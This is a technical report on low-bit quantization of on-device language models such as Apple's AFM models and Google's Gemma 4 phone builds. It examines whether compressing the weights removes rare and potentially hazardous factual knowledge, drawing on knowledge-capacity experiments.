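# Low-bit quantization and the loss of long-tail factual recall in on-device language models

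## What low-bit quantization and long-tail facts are

Low-bit quantization shrinks a neural network by storing each of its weights in a few bits instead of the usual 16. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. In a language model, they hold everything the model can produce without looking anything up, including grammar, patterns of reasoning and facts about the world. At 16 bits, which this report calls full precision, three billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes. At 2 bits they take up 0.75 gigabytes, which a phone can spare much more easily. Quantization also makes a model faster. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) showed in *AWQ* that when a model writes text on a personal device, most of the delay comes from fetching weights from memory, and smaller weights take less time to fetch.

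Quantization also degrades a model, perhaps unevenly. Some evidence, much of it disputed, suggests that a heavily quantized model loses rare facts before it loses fluency or the ability to reason. If so, a model on a phone may hold less dangerous knowledge than the full-precision model it came from.

### Rounding a weight

Sixteen bits can form 65,536 patterns, four bits can form sixteen, three can form eight, and two can form four. A 2-bit weight therefore has to take one of four allowed values, called levels. Quantizing the weight means moving it to the nearest level.

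Two numbers fix where the levels lie. The scale, *s*, sets the distance between neighbouring levels, and the zero point, *z*, slides the whole grid up or down. For an original weight *w*, the usual recipe is

$$q = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}+z\right),\ q_{\min},\ q_{\max}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,(q - z)$$

Dividing by *s* expresses the weight in grid steps, and rounding turns the result into a whole number, the code *q*. The clamp replaces any code outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. The model file stores the codes along with *s* and *z*. When the phone needs the weight, software uses the second equation to compute ŵ, an approximation of *w*. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantization error as *w* − ŵ.

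For example, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on the models behind its phone features, gives a set of four levels equal to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the scale. The formula produces these levels if the codes run from 0 to 3 and the zero point is 1.5. With a scale of 0.2, four weights are quantized as follows.

| Original weight | Weight ÷ 0.2 | Code | Level | Value after rounding | Error |
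|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | −1.35 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.03 |
| −0.04 | −0.20 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 0.21 | 1.05 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.09 |

The average rounding error is 0.05, a quarter of the distance between levels, which matches what Lin and colleagues expect of rounding in general. The error is larger for weights outside the grid's range. For example, 0.9 also becomes 0.3. Weights that began as 0.21, 0.35 and 0.9 all have the same code in the file, so dequantization, which writes the stored values out again as 16-bit numbers, gives 0.3 for all three.

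With so few levels, their placement matters a lot. The conventional 2-bit grid is −2, −1, 0, 1, which has only one positive level. *ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Meta's comparison of low-bit methods, found that the balanced grid in the example works better at 2 bits, but that a grid with a level at exactly zero works slightly better at 3 and 4 bits.

### Shared scales and the effective bit-width

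A scale takes 16 bits to store, so giving every weight its own would cancel the memory savings. Sharing one scale across a whole matrix takes almost no extra memory, but the largest weight then determines the step size for all the others. A common rule, which Lin and colleagues use, sets the step size to the largest absolute value divided by 2 to the power of (bits − 1). At 4 bits, if the largest absolute value is 0.4, the steps are 0.05. Adding a single weight of 1.6 widens them to 0.2 and roughly quadruples the rounding error of all the small weights.

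The usual compromise is to cut the matrix into groups, often of 128 consecutive weights, each with its own scale and zero point. An outlier then coarsens the grid only for its own group. The extra numbers take up space, though, and an honest count of the bits per weight includes them:

$$b_{\text{eff}} = b + \frac{b_{\text{scale}} + b_{\text{zero}}}{G}$$

Here *b* is the nominal number of bits, *G* is the group size, and the fraction is each weight's share of the bits that store the group's shared numbers. With a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero point, 4-bit weights in groups of 128 take 4 + 20/128, or about 4.16, bits each. Groups of 32 bring this to about 4.63. The extra bits improve accuracy. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) quantized OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, to 2 bits. Cutting the group size from 128 to 32 removed about half of the damage to the model's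 language modelling and added roughly 0.4 bits per weight.

Published bits-per-weight figures do not all count the same things. Apple's 2025 report gives about 3.56 bits per weight for the company's server model, which is 128 bits divided among a block of 36 weights. Including each block's separate 16-bit minimum value raises the figure to 4.0. Developers also commonly leave some parts of a model at higher precision. Frantar and colleagues, for example, kept the tables that turn words into numbers and back at 16 bits. A "2-bit" or "4-bit" label is therefore a rough guide to how much room a model has for facts.

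### Rounding after training and during it

Post-training quantization (PTQ) takes a finished model and rounds it, with little or no further training. There are three common methods:

- Round-to-nearest moves each weight to the closest level, as in the table above, without regard to any other weight.
- GPTQ rounds the weights in turn, and after each step adjusts those still unrounded so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible.
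- AWQ measures which channels of weights meet the largest signals when the model processes sample text, and scales those channels up before rounding so that their relative error shrinks.

How much a model loses depends on the method as well as the number of bits. The standard measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text; lower is better. Frantar and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.34 for OPT-175B at full precision. Rounding each weight to the nearest of sixteen levels (4 bits) raised it to 10.54, worse than a full-precision OPT model with less than a tenth as many weights. GPTQ, also at 4 bits, gave 8.37. At 3 bits, round-to-nearest raised perplexity to about 7,300, leaving the model unusable, while GPTQ gave 8.68. AWQ works by protecting a small minority of weights. Lin and colleagues found that keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits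 repaired most of the damage that 3-bit rounding did to a smaller OPT model, provided those channels were chosen by the size of the signals passing through them. Choosing the 1% at random repaired almost none of it.

Both GPTQ and AWQ use sample text, called calibration data, to decide what to protect. For GPTQ, Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages from randomly crawled websites. A sample like this will represent common language well but barely cover any particular rare fact, which is one reason to suspect that good average scores could hide losses in recall of rare facts.

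Quantization-aware training (QAT) includes the rounding in training. As Song and colleagues describe it, the developer keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights but computes the model's outputs from a rounded version, so that training moves the weights toward values that still work after rounding. The master copy is needed because single training steps are tiny. If a step lowers the weight of 0.21 to 0.207, its rounded value stays at 0.3, and without the master copy the change would be lost. The master copy accumulates these changes until the weight drops below 0.2 and its rounded value becomes 0.1. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would give the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the weights. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, calculates the slope as if no rounding had taken place.

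The difference between PTQ and QAT is greatest at 2 bits. In *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied GPTQ to the open Qwen3 models and found the 2-bit versions hardly better than guessing on four-way multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues used QAT to produce usable 2-bit models, but these levelled off below full-precision accuracy, which the 3-bit and 4-bit models nearly reached. They also found that QAT shifted the weights by 10 to 20% at 3 and 4 bits, which they interpret as compensation for rounding, and by around 40% at 2 bits and below, which they describe as reconstruction.

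QAT therefore partly rebuilds a model while reducing it to 2 bits, so experiments that round a finished model may be a poor guide to what a QAT model has lost. This matters here because Zhou and colleagues cite a count in which nearly 70% of quantization research since 2022 concerned PTQ for language models, whereas Apple used QAT for the 2-bit phone model in its 2025 report and says it also did so for its third generation of models.

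### Recall, reasoning and fluency

Factual recall means a model producing a fact from its weights alone, without a document or search results. "In what city was the poet Dante born?" tests recall (the answer is Florence). "A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes; when does it arrive?" tests reasoning, since the answer (16:15) can be calculated from the question. Asking a model to correct the grammar of "him and me goes to the shop" tests fluency.

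Many questions require both recall and reasoning. To answer whether Dante was born before Petrarch, for example, a model must recall two dates and compare them. Test sets also mix the two, so researchers have to use judgement to classify them. Zhou and colleagues divide theirs into memorization (exact lookup of details such as names and dates), application and reasoning. They put MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions that requires recalling many facts, under application, but another team could reasonably have classified it differently.

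"Knowledge-intensive task" is a broader term. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus et al., 2020), a benchmark of such tasks, uses it for work for which even a person needs access to a large body of information, such as fact checking, open-ended question answering and informed conversation. Systems in that benchmark could search Wikipedia. A knowledge-intensive task measures recall only when the model does it closed-book, without searching.

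Longer reasoning cannot replace factual recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) models long-tail questions as "arbitrary facts", such as a particular person's birthday, whose answers no general pattern implies. Longer reasoning only reprocesses what a fixed model already contains, so by a standard result of information theory it cannot add information about the answer. In the paper's experiments, 14 models answered factual questions without tools at several levels of reasoning effort. At its highest setting, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning, but its accuracy barely changed. There were some gains on questions that take several steps. For a quantized model, this implies that longer reasoning cannot recover a fact entirely lost from the weights, though it can correct an arithmetic slip by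 redoing the calculation.

Fluency scores such as perplexity are also a weak check on recall. Perplexity averages over every word in a text, and a page that mentions Dante's birthplace once contains hundreds of other words. A model could lose that fact with almost no effect on the average. A small rise in perplexity, such as the 0.03-point increase when GPTQ quantized OPT-175B to 4 bits, could occur whether the model lost many rare facts or none.

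### Long-tail facts

A long-tail fact is one that appears rarely in the training data. The name comes from the shape of the frequency distribution, in which a few facts appear on the web very often and a very large number appear only a few times or once.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed that a model's recall of a fact depends strongly on how many training documents mention it. For each of many trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with public training data, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. The count is rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample had information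 relevant to the question. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the pattern isn't explained by rare questions being harder. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents.

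These results all come from full-precision models. Even before quantization, large models recall rare facts poorly, and the small models that fit on phones do worse. This complicates any claim about what quantization removes, because a score that starts near zero cannot fall far, which is known as the floor effect.

Counting documents is one of several ways to measure rarity. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge and treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient. The survey's examples include little-used languages, local history and specialist subjects such as rare diseases, the rules of lower courts and old craft techniques. They also include procedural and tacit knowledge, which practitioners seldom write down. Rounding may affect a procedure, which consists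 of many facts in the right order, differently from a single association between two names, such as a person and their city of birth.

### The argument from quantization to safety

Hazardous knowledge here means information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, mainly in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. The argument that phone models hold less of it has four premises.

1. Phones ship language models with weights of 4 bits or fewer.
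2. That precision costs a model more of its long-tail facts than of its reasoning or fluency.
3. The details that make knowledge hazardous are long-tail facts.
4. Someone who extracts the weights from a phone cannot undo the loss.

These points imply that shipped weights carry less hazardous knowledge than tests of the full-precision model suggest, but they don't establish how much less. A developer who runs its safety tests on the low-bit model itself has no gap to correct for.

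The premise about phones is the easiest to check, but "4 bits or fewer" covers a wide range. Four-bit models can perform almost as well as full-precision models, while 2-bit models generally do not, so a finding at one setting may not hold at the other.

The premise about long-tail facts combines two independent claims: that recall suffers more than reasoning, and that rare facts are lost before common ones. The second has a plausible mechanism. According to work that Badhe and colleagues survey, networks pack more features into their weights than they have separate room for, and rare features end up in overlapping, noisy parts of the representation, where a little extra noise might be enough to obscure them. However, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found that compression to 3 and 4 bits had a milder effect on long-tail examples,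 contrary to earlier reports that it harms them most.

Whether hazardous details are rare depends on the training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect. Kandpal and colleagues could count documents for BLOOM because its corpus was public, but for OpenAI's GPT-3 they had to extrapolate from a substitute dataset. The long tail includes specialist and tacit knowledge, which supports the premise that hazardous details are rare. However, much of the science behind any hazard is ordinary textbook material, and a model that retains this material but loses the details may still be of some use to someone who intends harm.

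The table of rounded weights shows why the original weights cannbe calculated from the codes alone. Additional training may still regain some of the lost quality. Apple adds small sets of trained weights, called recovery adapters, for this purpose, and an outsider with suitable data might try something similar. If a developer has published the full-precision weights, nobody needs to repair the low-bit copy.

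The argument matters because developers have less control over a model once it is on a phone. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can monitor requests, tighten the model's refusals, or withdraw it altogether. A phone model is a file on hardware that belongs to someone else, and these files are getting larger. The Next Web's *Apple’s real AI story isn’t Siri* describes a 20-billion-parameter model that runs from the iPhone's flash storage. An update can replace the file on phones that install it, but not copies that people have already made. If a developer relies on quantization to remove hazardous knowledge and later finds that it didn't, the developer cannot withdraw those copies.

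## The precision of the models phones ship

The bit-width of a phone's language model depends on its maker, and some makers have published more detail than others. Apple has described step by step how it compressed its 2025 model, but has given no bit-width for its 2026 models. Google has described the phone versions of Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download. Its announcements of Gemini Nano 4, the related model that comes with new Android phones, do not include its bit-width.

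### Apple's 2025 recipe

Apple's 2025 on-device model has about 3 billion parameters. Apple (2025) lists 2 bits per weight for the decoder, the layers that do most of the computation, and 4 bits for the embedding table, which turns words into numbers. Apple also reduces the model's cache to 8 bits, but the cache stores the current conversation and nothing from training. The 4-bit table raises the average above 2 bits per weight. If the table made up a tenth of the parameters, the average would be 2.2 bits.

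Apple got to 2 bits by QAT, which followed the same stages as the full-precision training but with fewer iterations. The hard part is choosing the distance between the levels, since a scale set by the largest weight alone is too coarse for the others. In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple multiplies the largest weight by a factor *f*, which training adjusts along with everything else:

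$$s = \frac{f \cdot \max(|W|)}{q_{\max}}$$

Suppose the largest weight in a matrix is 1.6 and nearly all the others lie between −0.3 and 0.3. Let *q*<sub>max</sub> be the outermost level, 1.5. If *f* is 1, the scale is about 1.07 and the four levels fall at roughly ±0.53 and ±1.6. Every ordinary weight then rounds to 0.53 or −0.53, so the file stores little more than its sign. A smaller *f* moves the levels closer to the ordinary weights.

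Apple found that 2-bit training was stable only with a good starting value for *f*. Its method estimates a cut-off, *c*, that reflects the central bulk of the weights, and refines it over several rounds by rebalancing the weights above and below it. It then sets *f* to *c* divided by the largest weight. In the example, a cut-off of 0.3 gives an *f* of about 0.19 and a scale of 0.2, which puts the levels at ±0.1 and ±0.3. The weight of 1.6 shrinks to 0.3, which is a large error, but the errors on thousands of other weights become much smaller. Training can then shift the other weights to compensate.

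Apple chose the balanced grid because it led to fewer sudden jumps in error during training than the conventional one. Apple also turned off weight decay, a routine technique that pulls weights toward zero, so that the weights would spread across all four levels instead of bunching around the middle. It kept a running average of the master weights, which evened out their fluctuations and improved the 2-bit model's scores.

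After QAT, Apple freezes the 2-bit weights and trains low-rank recovery adapters, each of which corrects a weight matrix by adding the product of two much thinner matrices. A matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million weights. An adapter of rank 32, the size produced by Apple's toolkit for outside developers, would add about 131,000 more, or 3%. Stored at 16 bits each, these would add half a bit for every weight in the matrix, so a "2-bit" model can use noticeably more than 2 bits per weight. This is only an illustration, since the recovery adapters may have a different rank. Apple trains them on the same data recipe as the base model, so a test of the 2-bit weights alone could underestimate what the shipped model knows. With the adapters in place, Apple reports only small changes in benchmark scores.

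Apple's technical report, the better authority on its own model, gives the rounding formula and four evenly spaced levels for the 2-bit scheme. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chips and the models that run on them, describes the model as using "aggressive low-bit palettization" rather than the uniform 2-bit scheme "sometimes reported". Palettization stores each weight as a pointer into a short list of values, which need not be evenly spaced. The difference would matter little for storage, because a pointer into a list of four values also takes 2 bits.

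Apple states that the model is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". It recommends the model for summarizing, extracting names and other details from text, rewriting, and short dialogue, tasks where the user or the app supplies most of the facts. This disclaimer is poor evidence that quantization removed knowledge, because it describes the model's intended use rather than what its weights contain. Apple did try to improve the model's knowledge in a late stage of training, along with its mathematics, code and languages. A model of 3 billion parameters would also know relatively little at any precision.

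### The 2026 models and their missing bit-width

In June 2026 Apple announced its third generation of models, two of which run on the device. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion parameters and is dense, meaning it uses all its weights to produce every word. Apple's graders preferred its answers on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%.

AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, too many to fit in a phone's working memory at any ordinary precision. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only part of it into working memory. A small block of the network processes the prompt and selects "experts", groups of weights that suit the request. The phone loads these alongside a large group of shared experts that are always active. The model repeats the selection periodically as it generates the answer. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time, depending on the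 task. The only iPhones that can run it are the iPhone 17 Pro and later, according to Krause's *Apple Foundation Modelle*.

Apple says it used QAT to compress these models "substantially" but doesn't give the number of bits. It promised a technical report for later that summer, but there is no public sign that one has appeared. Simon (2026) noted in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that, as of October 25, Apple still had not published a model card (the page where a developer normally describes a model) for Core Advanced.

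Simon's own measurements allow an estimate. The storage a model needs, in bytes, is its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight:

| Weights | 16 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |

On a MacBook Pro, Simon found that the 20 billion parameters occupy a 4.95 GB file, or 1.98 bits each. The model also keeps 636 MiB of weights loaded in memory. If these are not part of the file, the average rises to about 2.2 bits. Either way, the file is about half the size that 4-bit weights would need. The estimate is uncertain because "20 billion" is a rounded figure, an average of 2 bits could come from a mixture of higher and lower precisions, and the iPhone's copy might differ from the Mac's. Still, Core Advanced very probably uses about 2 bits per weight, like the 2025 model. AFM 3 Core has no comparable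 measurement.

Simon also reports that Apple's current developer guide lists basic mathematics, code and logical reasoning as "capabilities to avoid" with the on-device model. On 20 mathematics problems, Core Advanced finished last of the four models Simon ran. Apple's phone models are evidently weak at more than world knowledge, so their limits alone don't support the idea that compression removes facts and leaves reasoning intact.

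### Gemini Nano and the phone builds of Gemma 4

Gemini Nano is Google's counterpart to Apple's on-device models. In April 2026, *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) reported that Gemini Nano was on more than 140 million devices and announced that the next version, Gemini Nano 4, would be based on Gemma 4. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026), published the same day, named the two sizes for Android as E2B, the faster one, and E4B, the more capable one.

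Gemini Nano 4 has since shipped. Li (2026), in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, reported in August that the first devices with it were the four Google Pixel 11 phones and three Samsung folding phones, the Galaxy Z Flip8, Z Fold8 and Z Fold8 Ultra. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, listed the same seven phones. Most of the 140 million devices therefore run earlier versions of Nano, whose precision may differ.

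Neither of Google's April posts gives a bit-width for Nano 4. Chou and Chang mention "additional performance optimizations" beyond those in the Gemma preview, which could include a different quantization. The Gemma builds are the closest documented models, but the model on a Pixel 11 may differ from them in precision.

Google released QAT versions of Gemma 4 on June 5, 2026 (Android Authority, 2026). One version uses a common 4-bit format that also suits laptops. E2B and E4B also come in a second format, made for phones. In *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google says it cut "the specific parts of the model that generate tokens" (words and word fragments) to 2 bits and kept "the core reasoning layers" at higher precision. A copy of Google's model card, *gemma 4 E2B it litert lm*, describes the result as a mixture of 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit weights.

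This division of the bits matters to the safety argument because, if Google deliberately protects the layers it associates with reasoning, a phone model could lose recall faster than reasoning by design, even if rounding doesn't generally have that effect. But in its descriptions, Google doesn't say which layers are 2-bit or show that they hold more facts than the rest. Google claims that its QAT models perform almost identically to the originals, but gives no separate figures for factual recall with that claim.

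Lower precision explains only part of the memory savings in these builds. Google puts E2B at 11.4 GB with 16-bit weights and 1.1 GB in the phone format, a tenfold reduction. Going from 16 bits to 2 could give at most an eightfold one. Part of the reduction comes from leaving E2B's large embedding tables in storage. Each layer has its own table, with a small set of numbers for every token, and the phone looks up entries as it needs them. These tables are why E2B has 5.1 billion parameters in total but only 2.3 billion "effective" ones, according to soniqo's *Gemma 4 E2B LiteRT LM*, the page for another conversion of the model.

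An average over all parameters, including embeddings, is more useful. The copied card lists 0.8 GB of weights in memory and 1.12 GB of embeddings, for a total of 1.92 GB, or 3.0 bits for each of the 5.1 billion parameters. Google gives 2.58 GB for the complete E2B file, which would be 4.0 bits per parameter, but that file may include image and sound components that the 1.92 GB total leaves out. The E4B file is 3.65 GB. Google's 16-bit memory figure for E4B, without the 20% it adds for overhead, implies 7.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the file averages a little under 4 bits per parameter.

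Other builds of the same model use other precisions. The chip designer Arm offers a version of E2B with 4-bit weights and embeddings. Arm's *Gemma-4-E2B-IT 8da4w+emb4* states that the company quantized the model without fine-tuning, so this is PTQ. Stegmüller's *Lokales KI-Modell* reports that Google's package for the AI chip in the Pixel 10 takes up 3.11 GB, which is nearly 5 bits per parameter if the package contains only the model's weights. Two phones running "Gemma 4 E2B" may therefore have models that lost different amounts of factual recall. Google also publishes the unquantized 16-bit weights.

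The premise that phones ship weights of 4 bits or fewer is broadly right for the models with published figures, at least on average. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that by 2026 flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits. Precision near 2 bits, where any loss of facts should be greatest, is documented much less often. Apple documents it for one model, Simon's file size implies it for a second, and Google uses it for parts of Gemma.

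### More weights at fewer bits

Low precision also lets a developer fit a larger model into the same space, and the larger model may know more. Suppose each weight holds *c*(*b*) bits' worth of facts when stored at *b* bits. A file of *S* bytes has room for 8*S*/*b* weights, so the whole model holds

$$K = \frac{8S}{b}\,c(b)$$

In a fixed amount of memory, halving the bits per weight doubles the number of weights. The model then holds more facts as long as each weight loses less than half of the facts it held. In 5 GB, a developer could ship 2.5 billion weights at 16 bits or 20 billion at 2 bits. The 2-bit model would hold more facts if each of its weights held more than an eighth as much as a 16-bit weight.

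Full-precision weights probably use more bits than necessary, since Frantar and colleagues' 4-bit GPTQ version of OPT-175B predicted text almost as well as the original. The version they quantized by simple rounding did much worse, so the advantage of a larger model depends on how well the developer quantizes it. Neither result shows how well the quantized models recalled rare facts.

For Apple's phones, the growth in size may matter more than the bit-width. Core Advanced has nearly seven times as many weights as the 2025 model, at what looks like the same precision. If the number of facts grows in proportion, it holds nearly seven times as many. It would also hold more than a 3-billion-parameter model at full precision, as long as each of its weights stored more than about 15% as much as a full-precision weight. The sparse design complicates this comparison, because experts that the model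 doesn't select for a prompt contribute nothing to the answer, and a fact spread over several experts might be hard to recall. But all the experts are on the device, and a different prompt can select different ones.

A low-bit model can therefore hold less hazardous knowledge than its full-precision version but more than the phone model it replaced. The safety argument concerns only the first comparison, but the risk from a copied file depends on how much hazardous knowledge the file contains.

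The table sets out the precision of each model. Averages marked "calculated" come from dividing file sizes by parameter counts.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per weight | Method | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device model, 2025 | About 3 billion | 2; embeddings 4 | QAT, then recovery adapters | How much the adapters add to the average |
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Not stated | QAT | Bit-width |
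| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, 1–4 billion active | About 2 (calculated, from a Mac) | QAT | Apple's own figure; any mixture of precisions |
| Gemini Nano 4 | Based on Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | Not in Google's April posts | Not in Google's April posts | Whether it uses the Gemma phone format |
| Gemma 4 E2B, phone format | 5.1 billion, 2.3 billion effective | Mix of 2, 4 and 8; average 3–4 (calculated) | QAT | Which layers have 2 bits |
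| Gemma 4 E4B, phone format | 7.5–8 billion (calculated), about 4 billion effective | Mix of 2, 4 and 8; average just under 4 (calculated) | QAT | Which layers have 2 bits |
| Arm's build of Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion, 2.3 billion effective | 4; embeddings 4 | PTQ | Which phones or apps use it |

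## How many facts low-precision weights can hold

Whether a 2-bit model on a phone holds more facts than a smaller full-precision one depends on how many bits of factual information each model stores per weight. This quantity, *c*(*b*) in the formula above, is the model's knowledge capacity. The bits measure information rather than storage, so a weight that takes up 16 bits of a file may hold only 2 bits' worth of facts.

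### Measuring capacity with invented people

Nobody knows how much factual information web text contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training models on biographies of invented people. A program draws each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random from lists of known length, then writes the biography in varied English sentences. Because the draws are random, a model can't work out one fact from another and has to store each one.

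Recording one choice from a list of *n* equally likely items takes log₂ *n* bits. A birth city from a list of 200 takes 7.6 bits, and a gender takes 1. The six attributes together take 47.6 bits per person. The names also carry information, since the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names belong to people in the data.

The score gives partial credit based on the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 in 200, no better than a random guess, scores zero. A probability of one half scores 6.6 bits, and certainty scores the full 7.6. A model that confidently picks the wrong city gets a negative score.

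For the whole dataset, the capacity is

$$R = \frac{N\left[(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + (\log_2 S_0 - \ell_{\text{facts}})\right]}{P}$$

*N* is the number of people, *N*₀ the number of possible names, *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and *P* the number of parameters. The two ℓ terms are the model's average losses per person, in bits, and measure the remaining uncertainty about the name and the attributes. The capacity is the information in the data minus the information the model has failed to learn, all divided by *P*.

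Suppose a model with 25 million parameters trains on data about a million people. If it learns everything, it stores 47.6 bits of attributes and 7.3 bits of name per person, or 54.9 million bits in all, and its capacity is 2.2 bits per parameter. If 15 bits of uncertainty remain about each person's attributes, it has learned 39.9 bits per person and its capacity is 1.6 bits per parameter.

Only the words that carry facts count towards the score, not stock phrases such as "was born on".

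Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. To reach 2 bits, each fact had to appear 1,000 times in training, usually in different words. With 100 appearances, the capacity was about 1 bit per parameter. The models could also use the facts they stored. After further training on questions about half of the people in the training data, they could answer questions about the other half.

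Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure using a different method. In *How much do language models memorize?*, they trained models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn, and measured how far each model could compress them. Their estimates were about 3.5 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights and 3.8 for 32-bit weights. Doubling the storage added less than a tenth to the capacity, which suggests that models leave most of their precision unused, at least for memorizing.

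### Rounding a model that is already full

If 16-bit weights hold only 2 bits of facts each, there should be room to compress them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by quantizing their trained models with GPTQ. At 8 bits, capacity hardly changed, even for models that were already storing as much as they could. At 4 bits, it fell from 2 to 0.7 bits per parameter.

A 4-bit weight can in principle hold 2 bits of facts, so storage space alone doesn't explain that loss. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that a good 4-bit model might need quantization-aware training, but didn't test this. This matters for phones because Apple and Google both use that method for their low-bit models.

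In *Linger and Lose* (September 2026), Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested how many facts low-precision weights can hold. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch with roughly 2.5, 10, 25 and 50 million parameters, at full precision and at 8, 4 and 3 bits. They also trained ternary models, in which each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times the scale and so holds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Each low-bit model kept its embedding table and output head, the matrix that scores each possible next word, at 4 bits. Every dataset held 2.25 bits of information per parameter, slightly more than a model can store, and each fact appeared 1,000 times in training.

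The table gives retention, the share of the full-precision model's capacity that each low-bit model kept. The last column shows how many times higher the ternary model's perplexity was than the full-precision model's.

| Parameters | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Ternary | Ternary perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 1.39× |
| 10 million | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.41× |
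| 25 million | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 1.58× |
| 50 million | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 2.88× |

Between 2.5 and 25 million parameters, the ternary models' perplexity penalty barely grew, while their retention fell by three quarters. A developer who watched only perplexity would have missed most of the change. The bottom row is less reliable than the rest because its 8-bit, 4-bit and 3-bit figures each come from a single training run. Oddly, the 3-bit model did better than the 4-bit one.

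The fall in retention as models grew is also odd. Paudel and Sheshappanavar increased the number of people along with the number of parameters, so each person had about the same share of the weights at every size. If the only problem were that three-level weights can't hold enough information, retention should have stayed the same.

### The late collapse and the birth month

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers measured capacity throughout training. The 25-million-parameter ternary models peaked at around 0.34 bits per parameter, then lost more than half of that. The same models finished with about 9.7 million bits of facts when trained on a third of the people, compared with 4.2 million when trained on all of them. The ternary weights could evidently hold more facts than they retained after training on the full set.

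The timing depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The standard cosine schedule starts with large steps and gradually shrinks them to a tenth of their peak size. Paudel and Sheshappanavar took models that had not yet collapsed and held them at a fixed rate between 0.0001 and 0.0002. All eight runs collapsed after 170 to 410 further exposures, while none of the runs held at the peak rate of 0.0005 did. Returning three collapsed models to the peak rate for 250 exposures didn't restore their capacity.

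The damage was in the output head, which has one row of weights for each word or word fragment. Larger rows can produce more extreme scores. The ternary models never learned people's birth months, so the training signal on the rows for the twelve months never faded, and those rows kept growing. In one run their average size more than doubled, and the largest month score rose from 431 to 11,879. The model was still guessing the month, but with near-total confidence.

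Changes to the data support this explanation. Removing the month or making it predictable from the person's first name prevented the collapse. Replacing the whole birth date with an unrelated twelve-value tag, which the model couldn't learn, brought the final capacity back down to the collapsed level. Each variant had two runs.

The collapse is therefore weaker evidence of lost facts than it appears in the table. In one of the models held at a low rate, measured capacity fell from 0.34 to 0.12 while the share of birth years it predicted correctly rose from 32% to 36%. The scoring formula explains the contradiction. The losses reported for this model imply that it had learned about 3.7 bits per person about the birth year and 1.3 about the birth city, but its confident errors about the birth month subtracted 6.8 bits. Paudel and Sheshappanavar count a negative total for the attributes as zero,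 so the score left out what the model knew about years and cities.

They acknowledge that it remains unsettled how much of the collapse is lost knowledge. Scoring the 50-million-parameter 4-bit model with a separate floor for each attribute raises its retention from 0.32 to 0.49, and scoring it with the method of Morris and colleagues raises it to 0.58. A retention of 0.06 is poor evidence, in a safety argument, that 94% of the facts are gone. The model may still recall a birth year as well as it did before the collapse.

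### Format limits and training failures

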